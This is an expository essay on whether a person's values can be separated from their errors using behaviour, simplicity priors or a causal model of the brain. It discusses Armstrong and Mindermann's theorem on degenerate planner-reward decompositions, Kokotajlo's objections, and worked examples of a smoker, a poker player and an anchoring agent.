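# Whether reading the brain can separate a person's values from their errors

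## The question and the terms it needs

People do what they want, but they also act from habit, on false beliefs and against their own plans. An observer who tries to learn people's values from their behavior has to decide which acts express those values and which are errors. Economists face this problem when they ask whether a tax leaves people better off, philosophers when they ask what it is to have a preference, and machine-learning researchers when they build systems that infer what users want from what they do. Behavior alone is not enough to decide, because the same behavior fits many combinations of values and errors. A natural hope is that someone who knew exactly how the brain produced a decision could also tell whether it was a mistake.

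### A smoker and three explanations

A smoker tells his friends that he wants to quit, then lights another cigarette. In *Adult Smoking Cessation*, VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues analysed a US national survey for 2022 and found that 67.7% of the 28.8 million adults who smoked wanted to quit. About half (53.3%) had tried in the past year, and 8.8% had recently succeeded.

He may smoke the cigarette because he likes smoking enough to accept the harm, and talk about quitting because his friends expect it. Or he may value his health above the cigarette and smoke it in error, out of habit or because withdrawal has clouded his judgement. Or he may value both, sincerely mean to quit, and give less weight to consequences further in the future.

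Psychologists and economists often model that last possibility as hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight of an outcome drops steeply over a short delay and much more slowly after that. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a weight of 1/(1 + d) for an outcome d days away. A person with that weighting takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, since tomorrow's $110 counts for only $55. Between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31, the same person prefers the $110, which counts for $3.44 against $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, the person prefers the $100 again.

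Suppose a cigarette gives the smoker 10 units of pleasure immediately and takes away 18 units of health a day later (a stand-in for damage that really takes years). The evening before, he weighs 10/2 = 5 units of pleasure against 18/3 = 6 units of lost health, so he sincerely resolves to abstain. The next day he weighs 10 against 18/2 = 9, and he smokes.

All three explanations predict that he smokes the cigarette. Watching him for longer helps less than one might expect, because an observer's conclusions depend on which errors the observer considers. Evans and colleagues built an algorithm that infers preferences and biases together from an agent's movements around a small map of restaurants. In one test, the agent went to a donut shop twice and a vegetarian cafe once. The algorithm, which allowed for temptation, slightly favored the view that the agent preferred the cafe, with a probability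 of 0.59. A version that did not allow for temptation concluded from the same three trips that the agent preferred the donut shop, and treated the cafe visit as noise.

Economists have met this difficulty in studying smokers. The "rational addiction" model, which Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published in 1988, treats smokers as people who foresee all the consequences of their habit and accept them. In *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, Gruber and Köszegi (2001) tested whether smokers do look ahead by studying the period after a US state enacted a cigarette tax rise but before it took effect. Birth records, which note whether the mother smokes, showed that smoking fell during this period, so smokers do look ahead. But Gruber and Köszegi also wrote down a model of smokers who look ahead and discount hyperbolically, which makes their choices inconsistent over time. It made nearly the same predictions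 as the rational model, and they could not separate the two with their data. The best tax depends on which model is correct. If addiction is rational, a cigarette tax should cover only the harm smokers do to others, but if smokers are inconsistent over time, it should also cover the harm they do to themselves. Gruber and Köszegi put that harm at around $30 a pack, and in their simulations the best tax was at least a dollar a pack higher than under the rational model.

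The two models do differ in principle. A smoker with consistent plans has no reason to make smoking more unpleasant for himself, yet in one study that Gruber and Köszegi cite, smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above a daily limit. This is decent evidence against the model with consistent plans, but it doesn't rule out that the smoker is getting what he wants. He might enjoy making a show of his struggle and think it worth a dollar. That explanation is far-fetched, but it fits everything he did, so rejecting it takes more than a record of his actions.

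### Policy, planner and reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put the problem in terms that make it exact. A *policy* is a complete account of what an agent would do in every situation. A *reward function* is a rule that scores situations and actions by how much the agent wants them; "values" and "utility" are looser names for the same thing. The *planner* is whatever turns a reward function into a policy. A flawless reasoner's planner always picks the course with the best total score, while a human being's planner includes forgetfulness, false beliefs, temptation and every other source of error. A planner and a reward function that together produce a given policy are a *decomposition* of that policy. With p for the planner, R for the reward function and π for the policy:

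p(R) = π

An observer of behaviour sees only the right-hand side. This is like knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 without knowing either number. A person may smoke because they plan soundly with a reward function that favours smoking, or because they plan badly with one that favours health. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function.

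Even the discounting explanation has two versions in this notation, and both predict the same behaviour. Evans and colleagues place the discount in the planner, so the smoker cares about 18 units of harm and the shrinkage to 9 is a distortion. One could instead say that he simply cares less about tomorrow, in which case the discount belongs in the reward function and smoking the cigarette is not an error.

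*Identification* means that the evidence is compatible with only one answer, and the evidence so far is far from identifying the smoker's values. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to add a *normative assumption*, a premise about what is rational or valuable that observation cannot supply, such as "what a person says in a calm hour outranks what he does in a craving." They compare this to David Hume's point that we cannot conclude what ought to be from what is without some further premise. Most people make such assumptions without noticing. They judge one another irrational every day and often agree in those judgments, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that they share premises they did not learn from observation.

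Economists sometimes state their assumptions explicitly. According to *Anti-smoking policies and smoker well-being* (2015), predictions about how smokers respond to price rises are the same whether or not smokers are inconsistent over time, so some researchers have turned to smokers' reports of their own well-being. The article states that this approach assumes such reports are informative about a person's welfare.

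### What a causal model adds

A policy covers only what comes out of a system. A *causal model* describes how the system would behave if somebody changed any part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example, with three equations:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob, the gas level and the flame range from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat ranges from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). The other variables are 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the gas is connected, the knob is on high, the igniter is pressed and there is meat on the grill, then the gas level and the flame are both 3 and the meat comes out well done.

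An *intervention* sets one part of the system to a chosen value and leaves the other equations alone. Suppose a cook bypasses the controls and forces the flame to low, say with kerosene and a match. Flame = 1 then replaces the second equation, and the meat comes out rare. The gas level stays at 3, because changing the flame affects only what is downstream of it. A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would have happened had something been different. For example, the meat was well done, but it would have been rare had the flame been low. The equations also determine whether such claims are true, even if nobody tests them.

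Another grill could have identical controls but cook with an electric coil, with a flame only for decoration. The two grills would produce the same meat at every setting, so they would have the same policy. Forcing the flame to low would tell them apart, because with both set to well done, the meat on the gas grill would come out rare and the meat on the electric one would still be well done. Someone might hope to test the smoker the same way. If his talk of quitting is only decoration, interfering with whatever produces it should not change how much he smokes.

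### Three levels of access

How much an observer could learn depends on what the observer can access. The lowest level of access is to the person's whole policy, meaning everything he would do in any situation, including situations that never arise. The AI researcher Paul Christiano assumes this level in what he calls the "easy goal inference problem", which supposes unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a human would do after any sequence of observations, and asks for any reasonable approximation to what that human wants. He judged even this version wide open. In his view, a more accurate model of behaviour does not help, because a perfectly accurate one only reproduces the person, mistakes included, so an account of the mistakes has to come from somewhere else.

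Above that are facts about the process, such as how long the smoker hesitates before reaching for the packet, where he looks, and which parts of his brain respond to the sight of it. A policy, as defined here, leaves these facts out. Two people who would do the same thing in every situation could still differ in how quickly they act and in what goes on in their heads.

The highest level is a complete causal model of the brain. Like the three equations for the grill, it would let us answer any question of the form "what would the smoker have done if this signal had been half as strong?". Researchers who hope to reproduce brains in computers make a similar distinction. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) defines a simulation as matching a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing its internal processes, and an emulation as matching the outputs by running the same internal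 dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail.

Nobody has a causal model of a human being, or is close to having one. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* is a complete wiring map of the brain and nerve cord of one male fruit fly, with millions of connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and mapping all its connections is far beyond present technical and economic means, according to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain*. An emulated human brain is probably a few decades away, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. Even a full wiring map would fall short of a causal model. It would be like a diagram of the grill with arrows from the knob to the gas and from the gas to the flame, but no equations for the size of each effect.

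This report therefore assumes a complete model for the sake of argument, because the question is what such knowledge would settle if somebody had it, and practical obstacles would only obscure the answer. June Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* makes a strong form of the same assumption. Ku supposes that computing power has no limit and that the analyst already has a full, fine-grained causal model of the world, including the brains of all human adults.

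Including the world matters. In a discussion of Ku's project under the post *25 min talk on MetaEthical.AI with questions from Stuart*, a commenter gives the example of a thermostat in which a metal spring opens and closes a switch. Studying the spring alone can't reveal whether the device heats or cools the room, because that depends on whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. A model of a brain without its surroundings might have the same gap, so including them from the start is fairer to the optimists.

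### Two answers

One answer is that the workings of a person's brain determine what counts as his values and what counts as his errors. Examining a smoker's brain might show a part that weighs cigarettes against health, a judgement in favour of health, and a fault that stops that judgement from controlling what he does. The error would then be a fact about him, like a loose wire in a machine. Ku defends a version of this answer. Given a causal model of the brain, Ku's procedure looks for the decision algorithm (the steps by which an agent arrives at a choice) that mirrors the brain's causal processes, gives the most compact account of its behaviour, and interprets the person as charitably as possible, meaning as mostly reasonable. Ku responds to the worry that neurons don't really contain beliefs and desires by arguing that physical states are real beliefs or desires when they play the right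 role.

The other answer is that a complete model of the brain still leaves a free choice about which parts count as values and which as errors. The equations of the grill determine what happens to the meat under any intervention, but they contain no label for "purpose" or "fault". Suppose the complete model of a smoker's brain shows a craving signal overriding a signal that tracks long-term health. One analyst sees the smoker's values losing to a malfunction, and another sees his stronger desire beating his weaker one. They agree on every equation and on the result of every possible experiment. Without the model, they would have disagreed about where to draw the line between planner and reward function. Now they disagree about which circuits belong to the planner and which to the reward function.

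The commenter with the thermostat makes a related objection to Ku. Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that predicts everything from the laws of physics, would not need "wants" or "beliefs" to know which button a person will press. If attributing desires to the person explains more, the commenter asks, for whom is that explanation better? Ku's requirement of charity is an obvious target for this objection, because a rule about how to interpret people does not look like something one finds by examining a brain. Ku could answer that such a rule is part of what it means to have a preference. Whether that answer works is a question in the philosophy of mind that more neuroscience may not help settle. Christiano suspected that progress in cognitive science was more likely to show that the question "wasn't well defined" than to answer it.

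A complete model could also give a partial answer. It might rule out many decompositions, including the one in which the smoker tears up dollar bills for the pleasure of being watched, and still leave two or three that no further fact about the brain could separate. How much that would matter depends on how much the remaining decompositions differ. The smoker's friends would know enough to help him if the cigarette is a mistake in all of them and they differ only in how bad a mistake it is, but not if in one of them he wants to be left alone.

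## Why behaviour and simplicity cannot separate values from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function can be paired with any policy, by defining a planner that outputs the policy π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour therefore rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only the few planners that do not output π for any reward function.

The difficulty doesn't depend on the proof's unrealistic planner, which ignores what the person wants. A toy version of the smoker example is small enough to show this by counting.

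### Counting planners

Suppose the smoker is either calm or craving, and in each state he either smokes or abstains. The observer knows that he abstains when calm and smokes when craving, which is one of four possible policies. Suppose also that a reward function gives a score of 0 or 1 to each of the four combinations of state and action, so there are 2⁴ = 16 reward functions. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function, so there are 4¹⁶ planners, or about 4.3 billion.

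One of the 16 reward functions belongs to a smoker who values his health. It gives 1 to abstaining and 0 to smoking in both states. A planner that fits this smoker must map that reward function to the observed policy, but it can map each of the other 15 to any of the four policies, so 4¹⁵ planners fit, about 1.1 billion. The number is the same for a smoker who always wants to smoke, and for each of the other 14 reward functions.

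Suppose the observer considers all planners equally likely, whatever the smoker wants. Under every reward function, a quarter of the planners yield the observed policy. Evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than under the other, and this policy is equally probable under every reward function. If the observer began by thinking it twice as likely that the smoker values health as that he always wants to smoke, the observer still thinks so after learning everything he would do. Adding states and actions increases the number of planners and policies, but the planners are still split evenly among the policies.

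An assumption about the planner changes this. If the smoker always takes the action with the higher score, and could go either way when the scores tie, his behaviour rules out 7 of the 16 reward functions, including the one that favours abstaining in both states and the one that favours smoking in both. If he always takes the action with the *lower* score, the same behaviour rules out a different set of seven. So the observer can learn something from the behaviour only by making a normative assumption, in this case about how the smoker plans. Armstrong and Mindermann express this in terms of probability. The probability of a policy given a reward function is an average over planners, weighted by how likely each planner is, and it has no value until somebody provides the weights. Skalse and Abate (2024) start from the same requirement in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse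 Reinforcement Learning*. They say that an algorithm that infers rewards from behaviour must have a model of how the two are related, and that for human beings the true relation is practically impossible to capture in a simple model.

### What a cautious friend can achieve

Not knowing what the smoker wants would matter less if some cautious plan worked tolerably well in every case. Suppose a friend decides on each of ten evenings whether to hide the smoker's cigarettes. If he wants to smoke, each evening with cigarettes is worth 1 and each evening without them is worth −1. If he wants to abstain, the scores are reversed. The friend's *regret* is the gap between the best possible total and the total she achieves. If she gets every evening wrong, the total is −10 instead of 10, so her regret is 20. If she hides the cigarettes on five evenings, the total is 0 and her regret is 10, whichever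 he wants. No other plan has a smaller regret in its worse case.

The best guarantee available in general is half of the worst possible regret, as *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2017) proved for a related problem. The paper considers an agent whose reward signal may be faulty, such as a robot that receives a high reward for standing in the shower. If the robot distrusts that reward and bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes might be the faulty one. In the situation where most is at stake, let M be the best total reward anyone could achieve, m the worst, and G the total that a given plan achieves. The plan's regret is M − G. If every reward changes sign, the best total becomes −m, the same plan achieves −G, and its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, the largest regret possible, so at least one of them is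 at least half of that. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar theorem, with an example of two states in which no policy does better than alternating between them.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply this bound to an observer who sees a person's policy, which they treat as a corrupted version of the one that would have served the person best. The bound covers the worst case over every possible reward function, including implausible ones. A friend who had good reason to think that the smoker wants to quit would not split the evenings five and five. To do better than an even split, she needs some reason to consider certain reward functions more likely than others.

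### Simplicity as a remedy

Computer scientists call results of this kind "no free lunch" theorems, and many fields have them. Any number could come next in a finite list such as 2, 4, 6, 8, so nobody can predict it without assumptions. In practice people predict 10, because the rule "add 2" is shorter than the alternatives. The post *bias in rationality is much worse than noise* observes that most arguments for radical scepticism, from Descartes's demon to the no-free-lunch theorems, do not matter in practice, but that human preferences are an exception because simplicity does not help us infer them.

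Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A string of a million nines has low complexity, because a few characters of code can print it. A string of a million random digits has high complexity, because usually no program much shorter than the string can print it. A standard simplicity prior halves the credence of a hypothesis for every extra bit of program length. For the smoker, this prior would give each pair of a planner and a reward function a credence that depends on the length of the shortest program for the pair. The hope is that the sensible account of him, with his real wishes and weaknesses, would have a shorter program than the silly accounts.

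Three silly accounts are very short. As in the toy example, π is the policy of abstaining when calm and smoking when craving.

| Planner | Reward function | The smoker on this account | What a friend who believed it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | He wants nothing | Anything at all |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate score | 1 for each action that π picks, 0 for any other | He wants to do exactly what he does and never makes a mistake | Help him do what he would have done anyway |
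| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate score | −1 for each action that π picks, 0 for any other | He hates everything he does and makes a mistake every time | Stop him from doing anything he is about to do |

All three accounts fit everything the smoker does. The greedy planner picks the action with the highest score, and the scores are constructed so that this is the action he takes. The anti-greedy account reverses the scores and has the planner pick the lowest one, which gives the same action. These are degenerate pairs, which reproduce his behaviour perfectly but are useless to anyone who wants to help him.

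### Why the useless accounts are short

Comparing programs by length requires choosing a programming language, and a contrived choice could give any answer. Somebody could design a language in which the character "0" stands for the sensible account of the smoker and every other account takes millions of characters. Switching languages changes a program's length by no more than the length of a translator between them, but a translator can be arbitrarily long. Which languages count as reasonable is a long-standing open question. Armstrong and Mindermann get around it by calling a language *c-reasonable* if it takes at most c extra characters to convert any pair that fits a policy into one of the degenerate pairs, or into the pair with both signs reversed.

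The conversions are easy to write in any ordinary programming language. Given a program for some pair (p, R) that fits the smoker, running p on R produces his policy. The indifferent pair has a reward of zero and a planner that ignores its input and returns this policy. The greedy pair has a reward of 1 for the action the policy picks and 0 for any other, and a planner that loops through the actions to find the highest reward. Putting a minus sign in both the reward and the planner turns this into the anti-greedy pair.

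Proposition 7 of the paper follows directly. If the shortest pair that fits the smoker has length K, converting it produces each of the degenerate pairs, so none of them is longer than K + c. This holds even if nobody has found the shortest pair.

This result is weaker than it first appears, because a small difference in length can make a large difference in credence. Suppose the sensible account is the shortest of all and the conversions add 50 bits. The prior then gives the sensible account 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) times the credence of the degenerate ones. Simplicity favours the degenerate pairs only if the sensible account is longer than they are, which Proposition 7 does not imply.

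### Opposite values

The paper's result about opposite values, Proposition 8, needs no such addition. Suppose the sensible account is that the smoker values his health, aims for high scores, and slips when he craves a cigarette. If we reverse both his values and his aim, he detests being healthy, aims for low scores, and slips when he craves a cigarette. He behaves identically in every situation. The reversed account includes the same details about when he slips and how badly, and adds only two minus signs, so in a c-reasonable language its length is within c of the original. The sensible account might be a few bits shorter in a language with a built-in command for finding the largest item in a list, and the reversed one might be shorter in a language with a command for finding the smallest. Appeals to simplicity in other fields don't usually rely on a difference whose direction depends on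 the programming language.

The two cases that produced the regret bound were also a reward function and its negative. If the friend gives them equal credence, every plan has an expected total of zero, because it loses under one whatever it gains under the other, so she has no reason to choose any plan over another. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts that a preference for simpler models of human decision-making cannot exclude the hypothesis that people act to minimise the satisfaction of their preferences. It proposes starting instead from *resource rationality*, which treats people as making good use of limited time and attention. That may well be a good idea, but it is a premise about the planner, which is what the toy example lacked. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version in which biases were the best use of limited thinking in our ancestors' surroundings. They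 thought it would be extremely difficult to work out in practice and would wrongly equate human goals with those of evolution.

### Counting running time as well

The greedy account of the smoker is short, but it takes a long time to run. To score each action, a computer has to run his whole policy and check whether it picks that action. With a thousand possible actions, this takes about a thousand times as long as running the policy once. Brains have to work in real time, so it seems fair to count speed as well as length.

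In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two ways of penalising slow programs. One adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, and the other adds the running time itself. On the logarithmic measure, a thousandfold slowdown adds only about 10 bits. On the other it adds far more, and they avoid this penalty by allowing the planner to read the code of the reward function instead of only its scores. The greedy planner can then check whether that code is just a wrapper around a policy and, if so, run the policy once and copy its choice. This trick looks contrived, and one could reasonably refuse to allow it. The indifferent pair doesn't need it, though, because its planner never uses the rewards and takes no longer than the policy. A prior that penalises slowness therefore still leaves at least one useless account close to the simplest.

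Other repairs also fail. Limiting only the reward function's complexity does not exclude the indifferent pair, whose reward function is as simple as possible, and limiting only the planner's complexity does not exclude the other two pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but an observer could then divide the smoker's life into two sets of situations and use the indifferent pair in one and the greedy pair in the other. Armstrong and Mindermann remark that most such proposals come from a wish to escape the result rather than from a principled understanding of planners and rewards.

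### The unproved step

A preference for simplicity would favour the degenerate accounts over the sensible one if the sensible one were considerably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and argue for this informally. A proof would be difficult, since a formal definition of "sensible" would probably solve the whole problem by itself.

The main argument is that human error takes a lot of detail to describe. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for various goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. A sensible account of this bias has to include how strong it is for each good and each person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. More generally, any account of this kind implies a figure for how far the person falls short of his own goals in every situation he could be in. That figure is always zero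 under the indifferent and greedy accounts, and always the same under the anti-greedy account.

They also argue that the policy doesn't contain this detail, because people and cultures disagree about which acts are irrational. Finally, they point out that philosophers have discussed rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple recipe for inferring a person's wishes and mistakes from their behaviour. Economists did produce one, the theory of revealed preference, but it assumes that people behave rationally, so it treats somebody who fails at an achievable goal as having wanted to fail.

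### Kokotajlo's objection

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo thought that these arguments proved too much. Physicists also explain one thing by two. They explain the whole history of the universe, E, as the result of applying laws L to initial conditions C:

L(C) = E

Physics has degenerate pairs too. The initial conditions could be an empty void, with a single law that the list of events E then happens. Or the initial conditions could be E itself, with laws that do nothing. Either pair needs only a few more characters than the shortest program for E, so both are nearly as short as the shortest pair. The informal arguments also apply to physics, because the true laws are complicated, they contain information that E doesn't, and physicists have searched for them for a long time without finishing. If these arguments showed that simplicity fails for human values, they would also show that simplicity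 cannot find the laws of physics, which few philosophers of science would accept.

Kokotajlo then described the possibility that the conjecture would have to rule out, which he called the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. Perhaps the sensible pair is the shortest way to generate the person's policy. Something complicated produces a person's behaviour, and the shortest description of it might have his wishes in one part and his ways of pursuing them in another. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, because each has to include the policy, and the shortest way to write the policy would be to write out the sensible pair and run it. A search through programs from shortest to longest would find the sensible pair first.

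Proposition 7 is compatible with the sensible pair being among the simplest, and Kokotajlo argued that the informal arguments are too. The pair may be enormously complex, but that counts against it only if something simpler generates the same behaviour. It does contain more information than the policy, but so does every way of generating the policy, including the shortest. Physicists have also long worked with rules of thumb, without ever carrying out the search that the simplicity principle describes.

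He did not believe the hypothesis himself, partly because the shortest program for somebody's behaviour might have nothing to do with that person. A very simple simulated universe might contain beings who write out the person's policy, and a program that runs this universe and copies down what they write could be shorter than a description of the person's brain. A penalty on running time would help with this problem. He also suspected that a mature science of the mind would describe people with many components instead of two, and that choosing which components to respect and which to correct would then be a matter for philosophy. But he thought that Armstrong and Mindermann had not given good reasons for the conjecture.

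He also gave an everyday case in which simplicity seems to work. A man talks about helping the poor but gives little, and does so conspicuously and ineffectively. One explanation is that he cares about the poor, with a list of excuses for each lapse. Another is that he wants people to think he cares. The second is much shorter, and most observers would believe it. But this case supports the hypothesis less than it seems to, because both explanations assume that the man roughly pursues what he wants. That assumption about his planner excludes other explanations before simplicity is applied, such as that he detests being admired and is very bad at avoiding it.

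### Armstrong's replies

Armstrong answered that physicists have a different aim, which is to predict events. The equivalent for a person is working out their policy. A physicist with unlimited data and computing power would be finished, but an observer of people with the same advantages would know the whole policy and still have to divide it into wishes and errors. Kokotajlo responded that physicists also need to separate laws from conditions, in order to say what would have happened if things had been different. For example, the law "E happens whatever the conditions" implies that nothing would have changed if somebody had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet.

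That response is fair, but another participant in the discussion identified a difference that seems to matter more. The laws turn one state of the universe into the next at every moment, so a proposed law has to pass a vast number of tests. A person's planner has one input, the person's reward function, and nobody observes that input. An observer could try to get more examples by comparing people, or the same person at different ages, but would then have to assume that the planner stays the same while the reward function changes.

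Armstrong's main argument for the conjecture relies on the *bias function*, his term for a record of how far the person falls short of his goals in each possible situation. Both the sensible pair and a degenerate pair let one calculate the policy and a bias function, but the degenerate pair's bias function is trivial. He compared the degenerate pair to a compressed file that unpacks into a picture, and the sensible pair to one that unpacks into the same picture plus a second, intricate one. If the second picture is at least partly independent of the first, the file containing both must be larger. So either there is some simple way of getting the bias function from the policy, or the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones. He thought the latter more likely because nobody has found a simple way.

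Kokotajlo objected that this assumes what it should prove. If the shortest program for the policy already consists of the sensible planner and the sensible reward function, adding the bias function makes the program barely longer, because a few more lines of code would calculate it from those two parts. Armstrong replied that this might be possible but that the claim needs support.

A third participant argued that there must be many ways, say N, of dividing a person's behaviour into wishes and errors that are about as complex as the correct one. Without some special reason to expect otherwise, the chance that the correct one is also the simplest is about 1 in N, which is close to zero. Kokotajlo objected that the alternatives are not a random draw, because many of them are the correct theory with a small twist added, and a search that starts with the shortest program never reaches those.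 The critic granted that this reasoning has some force in physics, at least with unlimited data, because the world probably runs on simple laws that stay the same whatever state it is in. But the critic would be astonished if people had a reward function in their heads that they were trying to maximise and that drove their behaviour.

### Where this leaves simplicity

Kokotajlo is right that the conjecture is unproved, and Armstrong's best evidence for it is thin. Nobody has found a short way to infer biases from behaviour, but this is weak evidence because nobody has looked where the hypothesis locates one, in the shortest program for a person's policy. Nobody has such a program, and there is no general method for finding shortest programs. The disagreement between cultures about what is rational is better evidence, since a smoker's policy need not contain the opinions of whoever is judging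 him. But his policy does include what he would say if asked which of his cigarettes were mistakes, and a program that asks him might be quite short. Armstrong and Mindermann object that his answers would change with how and when he was asked.

The result about opposite values holds whether or not the conjecture is true. Kokotajlo objected that theories in every field have similar mirror images, so simplicity would be useless everywhere. Such mirror images exist in physics but are harmless. If physicists called electrons positive and protons negative, and rewrote their equations to match, every prediction would stay the same, as would every claim about what would have happened otherwise. But a friend of the smoker acts on the reward function without the planner, so a reward function and its negative lead her to do opposite things.

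The conjecture affects how much an observer has to assume. If it is true, the sensible account's only close rival is its negative, and one bit of information would settle the matter, such as the premise that people on the whole pursue what they want and not what they don't want. If it is false, many accounts are at least as simple as the sensible one. Armstrong pointed out that two bits would be enough to exclude the three degenerate pairs, but that others nearly as bad would then take their place. He also noted that anyone who kept adding information until only the sensible account remained would have defined that account by hand.

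Much therefore depends on whether a person's behaviour comes from separable wishes and ways of pursuing them. Behaviour is a poor guide to this, but looking at how they reach a decision might reveal it. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest in an appendix that someone who could read a poker player's decision algorithm might be able to tell whether she was playing for money or for love, even though she would make the same move in either case.

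## Whether a known decision algorithm has a part that is the person's utility

Computer scientists often count two programs as the same if they give the same output for every input. Stuart Armstrong calls this principle *algorithmic equivalence*. For example, a program that finds 7 × 8 by repeated addition counts as the same as one that looks up 56 in a table. An observer who accepts the principle and knows the smoker's policy has nothing more to learn about him. In *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* (2018), Armstrong drops the principle and asks what an observer could infer from the code itself, or from a diagram or brain scan that shows how the parts connect.

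One reader objected that this gains nothing, because testing enough inputs will reveal any difference inside a program through its behaviour. Armstrong replied that this is easy only with small, tidy programs, and that a few stray connections make it much harder. An observer who cannot test every situation may therefore learn more from behaviour and brain data together than from behaviour alone. Programs can also give the same output for every input and still work differently inside, like the gas and electric grills. The hope is that two accounts of a person that predict the same behaviour will differ on what happens inside him, so that one of them can be shown to be false.

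### Alice at the poker table

The best example in favor of reading the code is a hand of poker that Xavier O'Rourke devised and Armstrong presents in *Poker example*. Alice holds four tens in the last round of betting, and Bob can beat her only if he holds one particular pair of cards. Bob has raised and seems very confident. Alice can call (match his bet and compare cards) or fold (give up the money she has already bet).

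Alice may trust the odds, or she may take Bob's confidence as a sign that he has the winning pair. She may want the money, or she may want to put Bob in a good mood because she hopes to go home with him. These beliefs and desires can combine in four ways, but she has only two possible actions.

| | Alice wants the money | Alice wants Bob to win |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks her hand is better | Call | Fold |
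| She thinks Bob's hand is better | Fold | Call |

Asking her may not help, since people have strong reasons to lie about both poker strategy and attraction. Watching her for the rest of the evening would probably help a good deal, an objection Armstrong acknowledges in *Figuring out what Alice wants*. His earlier answer was that a wider view adds possible beliefs and motives as well as actions. Either way, the single hand is a clean test of what the code can add.

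In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, Armstrong writes the code. It uses two estimates of Alice's chance of winning. The estimate h₁ assumes that Bob's cards are random. There are 45 cards she cannot see, which make 990 possible pairs, and only one of them beats her, so h₁ is about 0.999. The estimate h₂ depends on how Bob behaves, and his confidence brings it down to, say, 0.3. A number a between 0 and 1 sets how much weight each estimate gets:

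1. Compute P = a × h₁ + (1 − a) × h₂.
2. If P > 0.5, call. Otherwise fold.

With a = 1, P is 0.999 and Alice calls. If we change ">" to "<" and set a = 0, P is 0.3, which is less than 0.5, so she still calls. Anyone who saw the code could tell the two programs apart. The natural reading is that Alice calls in the original because she expects to win and wants to, and in the altered version because she expects to lose and wants to.

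But this reading relies on describing h₂ as Alice's chance of winning, and the code contains only a number that falls when Bob looks confident. If Alice thinks Bob habitually bluffs, a low h₂ might represent her belief that his cards are poor. The altered program would then call because she expects to win, and her motive would be money.

Armstrong proposes to settle this by looking at what else h₂ does. Suppose it rises when Bob acts this way and then has to show a weak hand, and falls when he has to show a strong one. Or suppose it also takes Alice's own cards as an input and rises when they are better. It would then be hard to interpret h₂ as anything but an estimate of her chances of winning. He argues more generally that only a few interpretations of a program make sense once it is rich enough and well enough connected to the world.

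Armstrong tries this on a harder case from the word game Codenames, in which one player gives a clue and a teammate guesses the word it points to. Bob says "Aquatic" and means "Dolphin". Alice consults her map of Bob's associations and guesses "New York", and the feedback she gets makes the map worse every time. One could rename the map "the opposite of Bob's associations" and conclude that she is losing on purpose. Armstrong thinks it may still be possible to read her as trying to win if the map is part of a larger model of Bob that she uses whenever she sees or thinks about him.

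This seems right for beliefs, because they can be checked against the cards, which are eventually turned face up. It helps much less with interpreting the "<" sign. Once h₂ has a settled meaning, the altered program calls when Alice is likely to lose, but somebody could still say that she wants the money and has the rule backwards, and the cards would not show whether that is true.

### An agent swayed by a number

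Armstrong's anchoring agent is a simplified version of the people who named higher prices after thinking of higher digits. It hears a random number n from 0 to 99, looks at an object X, and offers a price:

H(n, X) = ¾V(X) + ¼n

V(X) is the agent's valuation of the object without the number. If V is 40, the agent offers 30 + 20 = 50 after hearing 80, and 30 + 5 = 35 after hearing 20. It could follow this policy because the number distorts its judgement, or because it enjoys naming prices close to numbers it has just heard.

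Armstrong then describes the agent's internal algorithm. The price is the average of the outputs of three subroutines, which assess how much the agent needs the object, how it feels on seeing the object, and how the object compares with similar ones. Different wirings can give the same price. Suppose each subroutine outputs 30 before the number has any effect. For the price to be 50, the number 80 must add 60 to the total. If all 60 goes to the feeling subroutine, the outputs are 30, 90 and 30. If it all goes to the need subroutine, they are 90, 30 and 30. The average is 50 in both cases.

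Armstrong considers four wirings. In one, the number affects the estimate of need, and in another, the comparison with similar objects. He counts its influence in both as error, because a random number has no bearing on how much anyone needs a keyboard or what similar keyboards are worth. In a third, the number affects the feeling. Armstrong points out that nobody would be surprised if hearing a scream changed how a person felt, so this wiring gives weak support to the view that the agent likes prices near the number. He regards the remaining wiring as neutral, which would be natural if, for instance, the number came in only after the agent had averaged need, comparison and feeling.

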